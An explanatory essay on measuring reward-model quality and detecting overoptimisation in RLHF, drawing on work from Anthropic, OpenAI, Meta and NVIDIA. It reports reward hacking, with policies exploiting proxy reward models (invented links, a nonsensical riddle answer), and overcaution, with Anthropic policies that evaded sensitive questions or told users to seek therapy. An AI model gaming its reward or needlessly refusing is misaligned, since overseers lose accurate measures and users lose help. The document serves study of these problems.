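Averaging labels doesn't remove mistakes that labelers share. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, so a reward model that learns to favour invented links will score as more accurate when tested against their labels.

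Random noise in the test labels can hide a real improvement. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set, and trained one of their reward models only on pairs with unanimous labels. When tested against one randomly chosen annotator's label for each pair, this model was 59.02% accurate, compared with 59.01% for a baseline without this training. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy was 70.86%, compared with 66.84% for the baseline.

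Wrong labels in the test set explain much of this. If a share $e$ of test labels are wrong at random, the measured gain in accuracy is the true gain multiplied by $1-2e$. With 30% of labels wrong, a true gain of 4 points is measured as 1.6, which is too small to detect with 1,000 pairs. Noise in the training labels did much less harm. A reward model trained on one random label per pair reached 70.96% on the unanimous test set, so a developer with a limited budget for repeated labelling should spend it on test pairs first.

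Test sets limited to pairs on which all labelers agreed are also biased, because they leave out many of the close pairs. Unanimity among three people is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If labelers in general split 60 to 40 over a pair, three of them will agree 28% of the time, and in 23% of those cases they will choose the less popular response.

Human labels are also least reliable when a developer is looking for small improvements. In the human evaluation of Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and were lower when the models were similar in quality than when one was clearly better.

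### From accuracy to win rate

An inaccurate judge can make an improvement look much smaller than it is. Suppose people prefer a new policy's response to the old policy's on 60% of prompts, with no ties. The reward model matches their choice 63% of the time, and its errors are independent of which policy wrote the better response. It then prefers the new policy on

$$0.60 \times 0.63 + 0.40 \times 0.37 = 0.526$$

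or 52.6% of prompts. In general, if the judge's accuracy is $a$, the distance of the win rate from 50% shrinks by a factor of $2a-1$, which here is 0.26. At an accuracy of 54.7%, the Llama 2 figure for negligible differences in helpfulness, the same 60% win rate would appear as 50.9%.

A win rate computed from a reward model's scores can also be much higher than the human win rate even when the scores are correct. Suppose people prefer the new policy's response 55% of the time on every pair, and the reward model correctly scores it 0.20 higher each time. If the developer counts each higher score as a win, the new policy wins 100% of comparisons. The reward model's accuracy is only 55%, but no reward model could do better on these pairs. Converting each score difference into a predicted probability that people prefer the new response, then averaging those probabilities, gives the correct 55%.

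A developer should therefore check for other causes of a gap between the two win rates before calling it overoptimisation. The first step is to average the reward model's predicted preferences on the same pairs that people judged. If the average matches the human win rate, the gap came from counting wins instead of averaging. If it is still too high, the reward model scores the new policy's responses too high relative to the old one's, but the cause could be a margin in the training loss or different labelling instructions for the training data and the test, rather than overoptimisation. Overoptimisation is a better explanation if the gap was small early in training and grew as the reward score rose.

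Nie and colleagues report a gap of this kind for the versions of their model that they developed before launch. Human raters preferred each version to the one before it 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model put the win rates at 53.6% to 57.6%. They don't report a tie rate for either set of figures. Independent errors would have pulled the reward model's figures closer to 50% than the human ones, so something else must have raised them. Counting a win whenever the new response scored higher may have done so. The two tests also used different conversations, since human raters chatted with the models while the reward model scored responses to a fixed set of prompts. Both sets of figures indicate that the versions improved, but they can't establish whether the policy had begun to exploit the reward model.

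### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Touvron and colleagues call reward model accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final quality of their chat model. Other things being equal, they say, a better reward model "can be directly translated into an improvement for Llama 2-Chat". They reason that evaluating a chat model is an open problem, while the reward model's task of ranking two responses has no ambiguity. But they attribute the reward model's low accuracy on close pairs partly to annotators' subjectivity, which is hard to reconcile with an unambiguous task. Their claim that a better reward model improves the chat model is also an inference. Testing it requires training several policies identically except for the reward model.

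Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* to validate their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. They ranked the responses with each of nine public reward models and paired the top response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one. They then trained one policy on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of scoring new responses during training. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified models, casting 12,190 votes in six days.

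The nine policies ended with Elo scores between 1172 and 1216, which means the best would be expected to beat the worst about 56% of the time. The starting model scored 1178. Five policies finished above it, and four finished slightly below it, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters).

To see which tests would have predicted this order, Frick and colleagues evaluated the reward models on about 16,000 earlier human votes and on questions with checkable answers. Accuracy on individual human choices was the best predictor, with an overall correlation of 0.77 with the policies' Elo scores. Results on the first version of RewardBench, then the standard benchmark for reward models, correlated negatively with Elo. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category of prompts predicted Elo better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit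 any weakness during training.

These correlations are based on nine reward models, so a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best predictor from many candidates also makes its correlation look stronger than it is. Some models also don't fit the pattern. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2-7B-Reward were almost equally accurate, at 62.4% and 62.1%, but the policies trained with them scored 1176 and 1204, with intervals that don't overlap.

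Frick and colleagues also tested how well each reward model could rank 20 existing chat models, and found almost no correlation between this ability and the quality of the policy trained against it. A reward model therefore needs separate tests for training a policy and for measuring its progress. Athene-RM-70B matched only 66.6% of individual human choices, yet its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, because many of its errors averaged out. Even a high rank correlation on other developers' models doesn't guarantee that a reward model will accurately score a policy trained against it.

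Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that how much a reward model's accuracy matters depends on how a developer uses the model. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25%. They first had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses from a language model, without training that language model further. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses, measured by tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions.

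The relationship was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models using PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. The starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged about 60.3, the score a comparable model trained with DPO had reached. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

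Meta avoided the worst of these mismatches in Llama 2 by building its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model and continually adding comparisons of the latest policy's responses. An increase in accuracy was therefore more likely to help than it would be for a reward model chosen from a public ranking. But Malik and colleagues found the plateau even among reward models that suited the policy, which suggests that higher accuracy doesn't translate directly into a better policy. Their finding may not apply to Llama 2, because they measured the policies on benchmarks, while Meta wanted a chat model that people preferred. A developer who sees accuracy rise from 63% to 65% has reason to try the new reward model, but still has to compare the resulting policy with one trained with the old reward model.

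## Scoring the policy with a second, held-out reward model

Labelled pairs test a reward model on responses that people have already compared, but the policy produces new ones as it trains. A developer can check these without new labels by also scoring them with a second reward model. If the policy is exploiting a flaw that only the reward model used in training has, the two scores should diverge.

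### Anthropic's split

Bai and colleagues adapted the idea from the usual split between training and test data. They worked in four steps:

1. They split their comparisons into two equal halves.
2. They trained a reward model on each half.
3. They trained a policy against one of the two, the training reward model.
4. As training went on, they scored the policy's responses with both. The reward model that took no part in training the policy is the held-out reward model.

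The two scores need a common zero before anyone can compare them. Since only score differences carry meaning, one model may score every response 5 points higher than another that agrees with it on every pair. Bai and colleagues therefore had each reward model score the same set of several thousand samples, and subtracted its average on that set from all its other scores. They call this mean removal. Suppose the training reward model averages 1.2 on the set and the held-out one averages −0.4. A policy with raw scores of 3.2 and 1.4 seems to have a gap of 1.8, but after mean removal the scores are 2.0 and 1.8. (Some of the paper's plots may use different sets for this step, so the height of a curve in one plot can't be compared with the height in another.)

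Subtracting the mean corrects the zero point of a reward model's scores but not their scale. If two reward models rank all responses identically but the second spreads its scores 20% wider, a gain of 1.0 on the first appears as 1.2 on the second, and a gain of 3.0 appears as 3.6. The gap grows from 0.2 to 0.6 even though the policy hasn't exploited either model. Two reward models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of similar data, probably have similar scales. If the models are less similar, a developer should also rescale each one's scores to fit the same human-labelled pairs.

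Anthropic ran the experiment with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one version, all seven policies trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, giving 49 evaluations per version.

In every case the two scores agreed closely early in training and later diverged, with the held-out reward model giving the lower score. Bai and colleagues describe training as quite robust up to about 150,000 samples and attribute the later gap to overoptimisation. If the held-out score is still rising despite the gap, the policy may still be improving, but more slowly than the training score implies. A falling held-out score is a stronger reason to stop training than a gap alone.

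The figure of 150,000 samples is specific to this experiment, in which Bai and colleagues capped responses at 32 tokens, compared with 128 in their other runs. Longer responses give a policy more room to exploit errors. Each reward model also had only half the comparisons, whereas the reward model for Anthropic's final assistant used all the helpfulness and harmlessness data. The experiment therefore tests a way of training rather than the final assistant. To monitor a production run this way, a developer has to permanently withhold some comparisons from the reward model used for training. This should reduce accuracy only slightly: the paper's rough formula for accuracy implies a loss of about 1 percentage point from halving the data, if its logarithm is natural.

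Bai and colleagues also conclude that larger reward models are more robust, based on two results. First, after 200,000 samples, the larger held-out reward models gave the policies more widely spread scores. This suggests that they were better at telling policies apart, but a wider scoring scale could have the same effect, and neither would show that they resist exploitation. Second, and more directly, policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter reward model. However, small policies were also less stable in training, probably because nearly all the comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models, whose responses differed from those of the small policies.

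### Reward and the square root of KL distance

Bai and colleagues plotted the reward score against the square root of the KL distance and got roughly straight lines for much of training. The lines were roughly parallel for policies of different sizes that used the same reward models.

Their explanation starts from the policy before training. Its KL distance from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so a small change of size $\varepsilon$ increases the distance in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The reward has no reason to be at a maximum or minimum there, because nobody has optimised the policy for it yet, so it changes in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Therefore

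$$\text{reward gain} \;\propto\; \varepsilon \;\propto\; \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

For example, suppose the starting model gives each of two replies half the time, and only one of them earns a reward. Raising that reply's probability to 60% produces a KL distance of 0.020. Raising it to 70% doubles the gain in average reward but increases the distance to 0.082, about four times as large.

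This argument covers only small changes, and Bai and colleagues take the straight lines as a sign that most of RLHF stays within that range. That is hard to accept at large KL distances such as 25, where the policy's responses are typically about 70 billion times as likely as they were under the starting model. A second argument applies to changes of any size. If the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy at KL distance $K$ can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ on average, and a policy that shifts probability towards high scores most efficiently gains exactly that. Bai and colleagues had guessed that their line might be an upper limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a limit of this form for rewards whose extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution.

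If the lines are parallel, a developer could plan for a larger policy by training a small one and measuring its slope. The developer could then use that slope and the larger policy's initial score to estimate how much reward the larger policy will gain.

A smooth reward curve is not evidence of quality, because its smoothness doesn't depend on what the reward measures. A reward for using commas could produce the same curve while the writing got worse. Developers need a second measurement to tell whether the responses are improving.

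### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made that second measurement under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model used to train InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against each proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

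They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, generates $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy and $d$ is the square root of the KL distance. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

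Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, and for reinforcement learning it is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. The peaks are therefore at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

| Method | Value of $d$ at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Value of $d$ at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
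| Best-of-$n$ | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\alpha/\beta$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(A caption in the paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With made-up values of $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d=2$, a KL distance of 4, with a gain of 0.8. Reaching that peak takes about 150 responses, since the KL distance for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$, reinforcement learning peaks at $d=7.4$, a KL distance of 55, with a gain of about 1.5.

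A developer can't find these peaks from the training score, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, eventually roughly in proportion to $d$, while the gold score peaked and fell. But a few early outside measurements might be enough to forecast the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to $n=60{,}000$.

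Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and training on the same data for four epochs didn't help. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

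Gao and colleagues distinguish two reasons why the gold score falls short of the proxy score. The first is noise, which inflates a high proxy score just as it inflates a winning checkpoint's score. Suppose the noise is independent of the gold score, both are normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance. The gold score then rises by 80% of the proxy's gain, so the gap widens steadily but the gold score never declines. They attribute the decline mostly to the second reason, which is that the proxy is scoring responses unlike those it was trained on. For example, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

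One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses to choose from, a small proxy reward model picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

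Gao and colleagues' experiment is a simulation that measures how far a proxy departs from another reward model, not how far either departs from human preferences. They say that it leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people want, and that it may not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the simulation with openly available models and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs, which is about how often human labellers disagree. Overoptimisation still occurred, so it doesn't depend on OpenAI's models or on perfect labels.

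A larger simulation connects the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In its theoretical model, the gain can't exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit. Doubling the comparisons raises this threshold by only about 0.7. The formula fits the experiments closely, but they cover best-of-$n$ and a direct reweighting of responses. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL distance for the same gain, so $\log(pM)$ is not a stopping point for an RLHF run.

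### NVIDIA's learned and reference reward models

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at NVIDIA with stronger models. They used Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a leading public reward model with 340 billion parameters, as the reference for response quality. Their starting policies were versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled several responses from the starting policy and paired the one the reference model scored highest with another chosen at random. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and then trained the policy against it.

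The learned reward model's score for the policy kept rising while the reference model's score fell. The reference model had supplied the labels, so the policy had got worse by the standard that the learned reward model was supposed to imitate. The fall can't reflect a difference in standards between two groups of labelers.

Even the best checkpoints improved little. The table gives win rates against the starting policy on test prompts, based on the reference reward model's scores. Exact ties should be rare.

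| Training method | 8-billion-parameter policy | 70-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Online, against the learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| DPO on the labelled pairs, with no separate reward model | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Online, against the reference model itself | 78.6% | 85.7% |

DPO did much better with the same pairs, so they contained enough information for a larger improvement. The learned reward model was the weak point because it had been trained only on responses from the starting policy, and online training moved the policy's responses away from those.

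Sun and colleagues also used the reference model to choose checkpoints, based on their average scores on validation prompts. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest learned reward would probably have produced a worse policy than the one in the table. A held-out reward model can therefore help developers decide when to stop training. The chosen checkpoint's validation score is biased upward because it was selected for that score, so the reported gain should be measured on new prompts, as it is here.

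### Errors that both reward models share

NVIDIA's reference was right by definition, but a real held-out reward model can be wrong in the same way as the training one. Bai and colleagues concede that their experiments are inconclusive for this reason. For example, their crowdworkers liked links that didn't work. If that preference influenced both halves of the data, both reward models would reward invented links, and the two scores would rise together as the policy invented more.

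Suppose the policy's score rises by 3.0 on the training reward model and by 2.4 on the held-out one. The 0.6 difference suggests errors specific to the training reward model. The remaining 2.4 could be all real improvement, or 1.4 of improvement and 1.0 of error shared by both models. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores can tell these cases apart without further assumptions, because adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every reward model's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

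Averaging more reward models doesn't remove the errors they share. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, averaging ten models reduces the error variance only to 64% of a single model's, and adding more can't bring it below 60%. How the held-out reward model differs from the training one matters more than the number of models.

| What differs | Errors it can expose | Errors likely to remain hidden |
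|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of one training run | Errors from the base model, the comparisons or the labelers |
| Comparisons, split at random | Patterns learned from particular comparisons | Labelers' shared habits and base-model errors |
| Base model or architecture | Weaknesses of one base model | Errors in the labels |
| Labelers and instructions | Habits of one labelling team | Mistakes that most people make, and base-model errors |

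Reward models that differ only in their seed are still partly independent. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds. When they chose responses by the lowest of the five scores, best-of-$n$ no longer overoptimised, so the five can't all have made the same exploitable errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that optimising for one reward model didn't improve the score from another trained on the same data. Combining reward models from separate pretraining runs worked better than combining ones that differed only in fine-tuning, but some errors appeared in every model, and policies still exploited them.

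Anthropic's training and held-out reward models are less independent than the data split might suggest. Two reward models of the same size probably started from the same pretrained model, and because the split was random, both halves of the data share the same labelers and instructions. The held-out reward models of other sizes vary the base model somewhat, but their labels still come from the same source.

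A different architecture doesn't guarantee different preferences either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models that had learned to exploit their training judge with models trained cleanly. The exploiting models did worse on benchmarks for the task they had trained on, but some of their scores barely dropped on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of responses. The paper suggests that the Arena-Hard judge happened to reward the same features that the models had learned to exploit.

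Of the changes in the table, only using new labelers can expose a habit of the original team. A developer can do this without hiring anyone by splitting the comparisons by labeler instead of at random, as OpenAI did in its five-fold test with InstructGPT data. A developer can go further by giving the second group of labelers different instructions or by using comparisons collected elsewhere. Meta did the latter for an additional general reward model when it developed Llama 2.

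However, a gap is harder to interpret the more the labeling teams' standards differ. If one team rewards caution and another dislikes it, a policy that becomes more cautious will score higher on the first team's reward model and lower on the second's, even if it has exploited no error in either. This gap can grow during training, as can one caused by overoptimisation. A random split avoids this ambiguity but misses habits the labelers share, so a developer who has the resources should use both kinds of held-out reward model. If the score falls only on the model trained on other labelers' data, the developer should read the responses before concluding that the policy is exploiting errors.

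Once a developer trains against a held-out reward model, it is no longer held out, and retraining it on known failures doesn't fix that. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a reward model by training it on examples of the behaviours a policy had exploited. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs. In the next run, the scores it gave kept rising while results on MindEval, a separate benchmark, rose and then fell as they had before, and most of the exploits were new.

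Afrin and Shihab recommend adding a measurement that works differently from the judges, such as a program that checks answers exactly. For most chat responses, people have to provide that measurement.

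## Having people compare training snapshots: Anthropic's 2022 assistant

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from their final training runs, which let them check the reward model's estimate of progress against human judgments. The policies improved a lot during training, but less than the reward model predicted. The researchers then split the shortfall into parts with different causes. A developer who finds a similar gap can follow the same steps to work out what to fix.

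### From choices to Elo scores

Crowdworkers compare snapshots in the same kind of conversation that supplies the training data, except that the two replies at each turn always come from different models. Each pick counts as a win for the model that wrote the chosen reply. The researchers exclude a comparison from the win rates if the crowdworker is unsure.

The researchers then find the Elo scores that make the recorded choices most likely. For models A and B with $N_A$ and $N_B$ wins, they maximise

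$$\log P = N_A \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) + N_B \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where $r$ is a model's Elo score divided by 174. This is the reward model's training loss with the sign reversed, applied to whole models instead of single responses. With only two models, the best fit is $r_A - r_B = \log(N_A/N_B)$, so 600 wins to 400 gives a difference of 0.405, or 70 Elo points. With more models, the fit gives each model one score that suits all the results as well as possible. If B beats A 60% of the time and C beats B 60% of the time, the scores imply that C would beat A 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them.

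Late in the project, Bai and colleagues deployed several snapshots at once, taken from different points in training and different weekly rounds. This let them monitor progress while collecting training data. They also hoped it would keep the data varied, because reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of responses a policy produces. They added the comparisons between models to the reward model's training data. A developer who trains on such comparisons needs new ones to test the next reward model.

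The main test covered two policies with 52 billion parameters, one trained for helpfulness and harmlessness and the other for helpfulness alone. Crowdworkers judged both on helpfulness only. To predict the crowdworkers' results, the researchers sampled each snapshot's responses to held-out prompts, averaged the reward scores and converted them to Elo. They set the starting model's score to zero in both the predictions and the crowdworker results.

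Human Elo rose during training, whereas Stiennon and colleagues saw a decline in their overoptimised summaries. But the predicted Elo was much higher than the human Elo, so someone reading only the reward curve would have overestimated how much the assistant had improved.

### Splitting the gap into parts

To find out why, Bai and colleagues measured the gain in four ways, changing one thing at a time. They plotted the results but didn't list the values, so this table uses invented numbers to show how the method works.

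| Measurement | Invented gain over the starting model | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's mean score on held-out prompts | 400 Elo (91% win rate) | |
| Reward model's mean score on the crowdworkers' conversations | 250 Elo (81%) | Different conversations |
| Elo recomputed from the reward model's choices in those conversations | 240 Elo (80%) | Choices instead of scores |
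| Elo from the crowdworkers' own choices | 150 Elo (70%) | People choose instead of the reward model |

In this example, 150 of the 250 missing points come from the change of conversations, 10 from using scores instead of choices, and 90 from disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers.

**Different conversations.** A held-out prompt is a conversation with other models, to which the snapshot adds only the final reply. In the crowdworkers' test, the two snapshots being compared wrote all the earlier replies too. The same reward model scores both sets of conversations, so the drop between the first two rows reflects only the change in prompts. Bai and colleagues found the effect of this change surprisingly large, and it explained a significant part of the gap.

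The paper doesn't explain why the gain was smaller in live conversations. One possible reason is that the conversation always continues from the preferred reply, so the weaker snapshot often sees better replies than its own and may imitate them. Whatever the reason, this part of the gap isn't evidence that the policy exploited the reward model, because the reward model could be right about both sets of conversations. A developer can reduce this part of the gap by tracking the score on prompts from recent conversations with the policy.

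The recomputed Elo uses only which response the reward model scores higher, not the size of the difference. If a reward model doubled all its score differences, the mean gain would change but the recomputed Elo would not. A drop between the second and third rows would therefore suggest miscalibrated scores, but Bai and colleagues found little difference.

This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it appears, because the recomputed Elo also depends on how much the score differences vary. Suppose a snapshot scores 0.5 higher on average, which converts to 87 Elo points. If the differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the snapshot wins 69% of the comparisons, which gives 140 points. With a standard deviation of 2, it wins 60%, which gives 70 points. Exaggerated scores could therefore produce matching results by accident. Repeating Anthropic's calibration test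 on the crowdworkers' comparisons would settle the question directly.

The last two rows use the same replies and Elo calculation, so the remaining gap comes from pairs where the reward model's ranking differed from the crowdworkers' choice. These include wrong rankings by the reward model, which a policy might have learned to exploit. But some of the gap could remain even with a perfect reward model, because it would always rank the more popular reply higher, even where people are almost evenly split. The most useful next step is to read the pairs where the reward model ranked the later snapshot higher and the crowdworker chose the earlier one.

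Bai and colleagues mention that preferences may not add up along a single scale, another possible cause that none of these steps isolates. Suppose snapshot B scores 2 points above A, and C scores 2 points above B. The scores predict that people would prefer B to A 88% of the time, and C to B equally often, and both predictions may be correct. The scores also imply that people would prefer C to A 98% of the time, but the real figure is probably lower. Comparing the first and last snapshots directly would show whether this matters.

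### Testing the value of new comparisons

Bai and colleagues hoped that comparisons of better responses would improve the reward model at high scores, where it was weakest. Their final reward model scored the responses in the newer data higher. The higher scores alone are weak evidence of better quality, because the responses came from policies trained to score well on earlier reward models.

Crowdworkers preferred the policies trained with this "online" data to the earlier ones, but the newer policies also had about 20% more data, better training settings and a reward model that could process longer conversations. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment with two 52-billion-parameter policies, both trained only for helpfulness. One policy's reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's responses. The other policy's reward model was trained on the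 same total number, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the initial model, from best-of-several sampling and from policies trained with reinforcement learning. All the training settings were the same.

Crowdworkers compared snapshots from both runs and clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Neither more data nor better settings can explain that result. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the online comparisons, since they made up only a third of the mixture. Another run that combined only initial and best-of-several data would have isolated their effect. The policies also trained on different prompts, because each run took some of its prompts from its own comparisons. And the crowdworkers may have become better judges by the time they labelled the online data.

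The experiment illustrates a good use of human comparisons, because people could judge both policies by one standard. The policies were trained against different reward models, whose scores don't share a scale, and each reward model would probably give a higher score to the policy trained against it.

### When one average hides two problems

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive. They might tell a user who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy. A combined reward score would not reveal this problem, because a large gain in harmlessness can make up for a small gain in helpfulness.

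The researchers found the imbalance by tracking the policy's score separately on ordinary requests and on "red-team" prompts, which crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful answers. They compared each score with the range of scores in the corresponding human comparison data. The policy's average was well inside the range on ordinary requests, but on red-team prompts it was far into the top tail, where the reward model had seen few examples. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and probably under-optimised helpfulness.

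A developer can run this check without any new labels. It compares red-team scores only with other red-team scores, so the two kinds of prompt don't have to share a scale. However, a score in the top tail is only a warning that the reward model has little data to support that score. The developer still has to read the responses to find out whether they are bad.

The way Anthropic collected its data contributed to the problem. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is harmless and easy to learn. Crowdworkers in the red-team task also chose the *more* harmful reply at each turn, to explore how far a model would go. Conversations therefore became more harmful as they went on, and the reward model's training data rarely included a thoughtful answer to a harmful request after the first turn. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned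 to have crowdworkers choose the best reply in future.

Later that year, for *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic gave crowdworkers a new instruction: if two replies were equally harmless, choose the one that explained its objection over the one that evaded the question. Under this instruction, the harmlessness Elo of a policy trained on the older human data fell late in training. The researchers suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive, which its reward model had learned to favour from comparisons made under the old instructions.

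An evasive policy can therefore lose harmlessness comparisons without becoming more harmful. To distinguish evasiveness from harmfulness, *Constitutional AI* also used a model trained to predict people's ratings of how harmful a whole conversation was. By that measure, a policy trained only for helpfulness became more harmful during training, while one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not. The two papers' human Elo scores are hard to compare, however, because Anthropic had also changed crowdworker suppliers.

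### How many comparisons a human check needs

The number of comparisons depends on the smallest difference the developer needs to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%, $\alpha$ is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and $1-\beta$ is the power, or the chance of detecting a real difference. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, so $n \approx 1.96/\delta^2$.

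| True win rate, ties excluded | Elo difference | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 52.5% | 17 | 3,100 | 4,200 |

Halving a model's margin over 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed to confirm it. The lowest win rate that Meta's pre-launch character models achieved over their predecessors was 50.2%, and confirming a true win rate of that size would take about 490,000 comparisons.

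Testing one pair of snapshots costs little in wages. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports paying its raters at least $15.50 an hour. At that rate, if each comparison takes two minutes, 780 comparisons take 26 hours and cost about $400, and 3,100 cost about $1,600. But a developer may want to test many pairs every week.

The table assumes independent comparisons. Anthropic's conversations typically contained about four comparisons, all made by the same crowdworker on the same subject and with a shared history. If choices within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the developer needs 1.6 times as many comparisons, or about 1,250 instead of 780. A small pool of raters is a worse problem. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the data. With 20 raters and a correlation of 0.05 between one rater's choices, even unlimited comparisons carry no more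 information than $20/0.05 = 400$ independent ones, so past a certain point the developer has to recruit more people. Lee finds almost no effect from correlated judgements in Chatbot Arena, but measured the correlation between judgements of the same prompt, and users there rarely repeat prompts.

The choice of opponent also affects how many comparisons are needed. Suppose two late snapshots are 300 and 335 Elo points above the starting model. Detecting the 35-point difference takes about 780 comparisons if the two are compared directly. Comparing each with the starting model and subtracting the results takes about eight times as many, because when one model wins most of the time, each result gives little information about small differences. Comparing late snapshots directly is therefore a more efficient way to check whether quality has started to fall.

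For *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic collected 10,274 helpfulness and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons across 24 snapshots. Each snapshot was therefore in about 860 helpfulness comparisons on average, so its Elo score has a margin of error of at least ±23 points. This is precise enough to follow a large improvement across a run, but not to rank neighbouring snapshots that differ by 10 or 20 points.

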